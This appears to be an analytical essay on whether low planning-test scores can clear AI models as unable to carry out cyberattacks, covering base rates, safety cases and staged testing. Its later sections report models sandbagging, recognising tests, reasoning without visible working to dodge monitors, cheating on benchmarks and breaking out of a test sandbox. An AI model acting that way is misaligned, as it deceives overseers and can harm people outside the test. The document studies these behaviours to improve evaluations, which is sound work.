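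The models should come from as many developers as possible and include some with low planning scores. Researchers would fit the formulas to models released before a fixed date, then test them on later models using an error measure chosen in advance. They would also report results with release date as an extra predictor, since Zhu found that timing and scale alone can predict nearly half the variance. With so few models, a simple linear formula is safer than a flexible method.

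Testing twenty models ten times on each of three networks would take 600 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute reported a cost of $85 for an attempt with Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, computing would cost about $51,000, not including staff time and the work of building the networks.

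## Using a planning score in a safety decision

A test that ranks job applicants roughly correctly helps an employer pick the best ten of a hundred, whether they are all strong or all weak. But a safety evaluator usually needs to know whether a model is too weak to complete a dangerous task, and a ranking can't show this, because even the weakest model of the year may be able to do it. The evaluator has to choose a score below which a model counts as safe, and needs to know how many dangerous models will score below it. A correlation alone doesn't give that number.

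### Errors at a cut-off

Suppose 10 of 100 models can complete a certain attack. An evaluator gives them all a planning test and flags those that score above a cut-off for further testing. This flags 9 of the 10 capable models and 30 of the other 90.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can complete the attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Cannot complete it | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

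Only 23% of the flagged models are dangerous, so most flags are false alarms. The evaluator will care more about the 61 cleared models, of which one (1.6%) is dangerous.

That percentage depends on the base rate, the share of all the models that can complete the attack. Let P be the base rate, α the share of capable models that the test flags, and β the share of incapable models that it clears. From the formula for a negative test result that Vrieze gives in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, the share of cleared models that are dangerous is

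$$\frac{P(1-\alpha)}{P(1-\alpha) + (1-P)\beta}$$

Here α is 0.9 and β is two thirds. The table shows what happens if these stay the same while more models become capable.

| Capable models (of 100) | Models cleared | Dangerous models among them | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 38 | 5 | 13% |
| 90 | 16 | 9 | 57% |

Base rates can change quickly, as they did in 2026 when models began to finish The Last Ones, the simulated corporate attack.

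When an evaluator tests a single new model, P is the probability, before the test, that the model can complete the attack. If its predecessor could already do so, P might reasonably be 90%. The new model would then still be more likely than not to be dangerous, even if its planning score were low.

The error rates may also change as the base rate rises. Suppose planning scores and attack ability are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.71, which reproduces the original example. If the base rate rises to 50% because models get better at planning, most will score above the old cut-off. The test will clear only about 6 of 100 models, and about 3% of those will be dangerous. But if the base rate rises to the same level because of better harnesses, planning scores won't change. The test will still clear 61 models, and about 30% of them will be dangerous.

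An evaluator must also estimate the error rates from data. If 9 of 10 capable models score above the cut-off, the 95% confidence interval for the share of capable models that the test misses runs from about 0.3% to 45%. To be 95% confident that the test misses fewer than 1% of them, an evaluator would need to test about 300 unrelated capable models and miss none, and far fewer than 300 exist.

#### The cost of each error

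Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test should lead to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. The planning test in the first example fails this standard. It classifies 69 of the 100 models correctly, while an evaluator who cleared every model without testing would classify 90 correctly.

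*Predictive validities* (2009) makes a similar comparison for graduate admissions, using a test with a validity of 0.15 when 60% of applicants are qualified and there are places for 30%. The test classifies 50% of applicants correctly, which is slightly better than the 46% a university would get by admitting a random 30%. The article concludes that the test does worse than random admission because it puts the random figure at 60%, which is the result of admitting everyone.

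Counting correct decisions treats a false alarm and a missed dangerous model as equally bad, which is wrong. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary full test. In the first example, an evaluator who also ran the full test on the 61 cleared models would find one more dangerous model, assuming the full test makes no mistakes. The extra tests are worthwhile if the harm from missing that model would outweigh their cost, as it probably would if the model could help someone attack a power grid.

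### The Taylor-Russell tables

In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that employers using a hiring test could use to look up the share of new employees likely to be satisfactory. The employer needed to know the test's validity, the share of applicants who would be satisfactory (the base rate) and the share of applicants to be hired (the selection ratio).

If a hiring test has a validity of 0.30 and half the applicants would be satisfactory employees, about 60% of the top-scoring half will be satisfactory, compared with 71% of the top-scoring tenth. So even a weak test can be quite useful to an employer who hires only a small share of applicants.

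An evaluator can be selective in the same way by clearing only the lowest-scoring models. The table below shows the percentage of cleared models that would be dangerous, calculated with Taylor and Russell's method.

| Validity | 10% capable, lowest 61% cleared | 10% capable, lowest 20% cleared | 50% capable, lowest 61% cleared | 50% capable, lowest 20% cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
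| 0.30 | 7 | 4 | 42 | 33 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1.3 | 37 | 22 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 30 | 10 |

With a base rate of 10%, clearing only the lowest-scoring fifth of models on a test with a validity of 0.50 is slightly safer than clearing 61% of models on a test with a validity of 0.71, but it avoids far fewer expensive tests. With a base rate of 50%, one in ten cleared models is dangerous even with the best combination in the table.

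Employers can sometimes avoid setting a standard for "satisfactory". *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) defines a correct choice as picking the best applicants, however good they are. If the ratings measure the right quality, the error rates then depend only on the share selected and the reliability of the ratings. If the reliability is 0.60 and an employer selects the top-rated tenth, nearly half of those selected won't be among the best tenth. Safety evaluators can't do this, because the number of dangerous models isn't fixed in advance and could be anywhere from none to all of them.

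### Arguing from failure to inability

Developers need a reason to believe a model is safe to release, and a low test score can be part of that reason. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

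The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an "inability argument", which lists abilities a model must not have and gives evidence that it lacks each one.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out such an argument for hacking. In outline, it has four steps:

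1. Choose a way that the model could cause harm. In their example, someone without technical expertise uses it to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. Choose proxy tasks, which are tasks that evaluators can actually run and that indicate the dangerous ability. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges.
3. Set a threshold, such as the score of an apprentice in cybersecurity.
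4. Show that the model stays below the threshold despite a serious effort to get its best performance.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers start by testing the easiest attacks that would still do unacceptable harm. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones, so developers don't have to test every possible attack.

A planning test could serve as a proxy task only if failing it implied that the model posed no serious risk of this kind. Goemans and colleagues accept two reasons for believing this. The task may resemble the necessary steps of the attack, or performance on it may strongly predict success in those steps. The first reason arguably applies to capture-the-flag challenges, but using a block puzzle would have to be justified by the second, for which there is still no direct evidence.

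Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail. Developers who want to release a model have an incentive to choose tasks it does badly on. This is a particular problem for planning tests, because changing only the names in a puzzle can lower some models' scores a lot. Scores on separate tasks also may not show what a model can do when it combines the skills.

Their template treats each claim as either true or false, though they suggest that future versions could attach probabilities. This would make the weakness of a long argument easier to see. If an evaluator is 95% confident in each of four independent steps, the probability that all four hold is only 81%.

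In 2024, according to Goemans and colleagues, developers mostly relied on inability arguments, stated or implied, which hold that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm. At least the simplest of these arguments no longer hold for hacking by the strongest models, which can now complete simulated attacks on company networks. The developers of these models need other arguments, such as that safeguards will prevent harm or that the model will behave well even though it could do damage.

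A recent system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model's tests, includes all these kinds of evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card, which covers biological and cyber threats, safeguards and alignment risk. Inability arguments are still used, though. The European code relies on similar reasoning when it lets low scores on lightweight benchmarks help to show that a new model is no riskier than an earlier one.

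### When the model doesn't need to plan

Using a low planning score to argue that a model can't carry out an attack assumes that the attack requires planning and that the model has to do the planning itself. The first assumption is reasonable for a long attack on an unfamiliar network, but the second is much weaker.

A person can supply the plan for an agent that plans poorly. An experienced criminal might know how to get through a company's network and want a model only to write the code and run the commands. In the customer-service experiment by Zhang, Xu and Chen, agents did better when they received a prewritten plan. A low planning score is therefore more reassuring when an agent works alone or helps a novice than when it works for an expert.

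Another program, such as a classical planner or a stronger language model, can also supply the plan. An agent might find and use such a program itself if its tools allow it.

The model may also have memorised the steps of an attack. Security researchers publish step-by-step accounts of attacks, and many company networks use the same software with the same weaknesses. A model that fails on renamed planning problems, as GPT-4 mostly did, might be unable to plan and still carry out a familiar attack.

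A low score may not even show that the model plans badly. In the same customer-service experiment, only the two DeepSeek models scored below 80% on the planning test, and their low scores may have come from badly formatted answers. An evaluator who cleared every model scoring below 80% would have cleared only these two, which were the best agents of the six.

Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by giving the agent an expert's plan and testing whether it can carry it out. If the agent still fails with a good harness and enough attempts, that is better evidence of inability than a low planning score, because help with the plan wouldn't be enough. The evaluator still has to run a realistic task, but the task can cover just a short part of the attack.

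### What a high score shows

A high planning score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Planning is only one of several things an attack requires, and in the first example fewer than a quarter of the flagged models could complete the attack. Evaluators usually flag a model because they haven't ruled out danger.

Screening with a planning score is less useful for current models, because the strongest ones score close to the maximum on the older planning tests. Any sensible cut-off on those tests would flag all of them, and the evaluator would have to run every expensive test anyway. A harder planning test would spread the scores out again, but someone would still have to find out which score on it corresponds to danger.

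Even success on a realistic task can mislead if the agent cheated. AISI describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert. If it had got in and found the answer, an automatic scorer might have recorded a success at the intended task, though the attempt would still have been worrying for other reasons.

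### Typical and maximum performance

Psychologists distinguish what people usually do from what they can do when they try hard. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' ordinary scanning speed with their speed in short, timed tests, and found little relation. They proposed that people show maximum performance when they know someone is observing them, are told to do their best, and need to keep up the effort only briefly.

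Whether an AI model's maximum or typical performance matters more depends on the danger. Someone who wants to misuse a model will try to get the most out of it, so evaluators need to know its maximum performance. Accidents and unwanted behaviour in everyday use depend more on typical performance. Planning tests and simulated attacks are meant to measure maximum performance, while alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, mostly measure typical performance.

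Evaluators have to do much of the work of eliciting a model's best performance, whereas a cashier can simply be told to work as fast as possible. To match the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues recommend trying many prompts, adding tools, improving the harness and training the model on examples of the task. Evaluators should continue until no remaining failures have trivial causes and further work brings little improvement.

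Evaluators can't know that they have reached the maximum. A government might train the model on a private collection of software weaknesses, or a better harness might appear a month after release. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold low enough to allow for this. It is hard to say how low, but a small safety margin could easily be insufficient, because a larger token budget alone can let a strong model complete much longer tasks.

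The same applies to a planning test. If the evaluator makes a model answer immediately when an attacker would let it reason for an hour, the score is closer to the model's typical performance than to its best. If the evaluator then applies a cut-off that was set using tests with long reasoning, models that should be flagged would pass.

### Models that recognise tests

A model might have reason to do badly on a planning test, for instance if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI has found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but as of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

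Models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

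The 96% figure comes from alignment tests, so it isn't the share of planning tests on which the model underperformed. It also doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed what the model did. In its own audits, Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

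Two other studies seem to disagree about that effect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models made worse safety decisions in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Stating the correct purpose moved the results in one direction, and stating a wrong one moved them in the other.

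peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by contrast, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on one task from 34% to 7% of runs with a single sentence about a test. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a quick and tentative experiment. The added sentence also explained that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, so it gave away the purpose as well as the fact of testing, which may explain the different result.

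If a model's awareness of a test's purpose matters most, abstract planning tests have an advantage. A model will recognise a block puzzle as a test, but it has little reason to connect the puzzle with hacking. A request to plan an attack on a described network makes the connection obvious. This is a guess, since none of these studies included planning tests.

Sandbagging would mainly make clearances less trustworthy, because a model can score below its ability more easily than above it. If two of the nine capable models that the test flagged in the first example had deliberately scored low, 3 of the 63 cleared models would be dangerous, or nearly 5%.

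Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal this, because a model may not need to write its reasoning down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this could also work out a correct short plan and then write down a wrong one.

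Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model on the task, which should reveal hidden ability unless the examples are poor or the model can resist the training. In December 2025, AISI published its tests of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

A simpler check is to compare a model's planning score with the score predicted from its general capability. If planning scores correlate at 0.90 with a general capability index, they rarely fall far from the prediction. A score 1.3 standard deviations below it would be off by about three times the typical error. The model might be sandbagging, its answers might be in the wrong format, or it might really be bad at planning. An evaluator shouldn't clear the model until they know which explanation is right.

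### Testing in stages

In staged testing, evaluators give every model the cheap tests first, then run realistic tasks only on the models they can't rule out as dangerous from the results. This saves money and limits the number of risky experiments. After an agent acted against real people during a cyber test in July 2026, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October. When an institute can run only some of its tests, it has to decide which models need them most.

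The way evaluators combine the stages affects how many dangerous models they miss. Suppose they add a short realistic task to the planning test in the first example, and this task alone would flag 90% of the capable models and 20% of the others. The figures in the table depend on the assumptions that the two tests make independent errors and that the full attack test catches every capable model.

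| Procedure | Full attack tests | Dangerous models missed | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every model | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Planning test only, then full test | 39 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Full test only if both cheap tests flag the model | 14 | 1.9 | 2.2% |
| Full test if either cheap test flags the model | 52 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

Requiring both flags before running a full test saves the most work, but a capable model is then missed if either test fails to flag it. Accepting either flag nearly eliminates the misses and still halves the number of full tests. This result depends heavily on the two tests making independent errors, and a model that sandbags or needs a better harness may score low on both.

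Evaluators should also give the full test to a random sample of the models they clear. Otherwise, they won't find out if the screening tests have started missing dangerous ones. If 1 of 61 cleared models is dangerous, a sample of 10 has only a 16% chance of including it. If dangerous models have become more common and 5 of 38 cleared models are dangerous, the chance of including at least one is about 80%. A sample of this size would usually reveal a serious deterioration, but finding nothing wouldn't show that the screening tests were safe to rely on.

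A clearance can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. For an AI agent, the evaluator should record the harness, tools and token budget used in the tests for each clearance, and repeat the tests when attackers gain access to a better harness, better tools or a larger budget.
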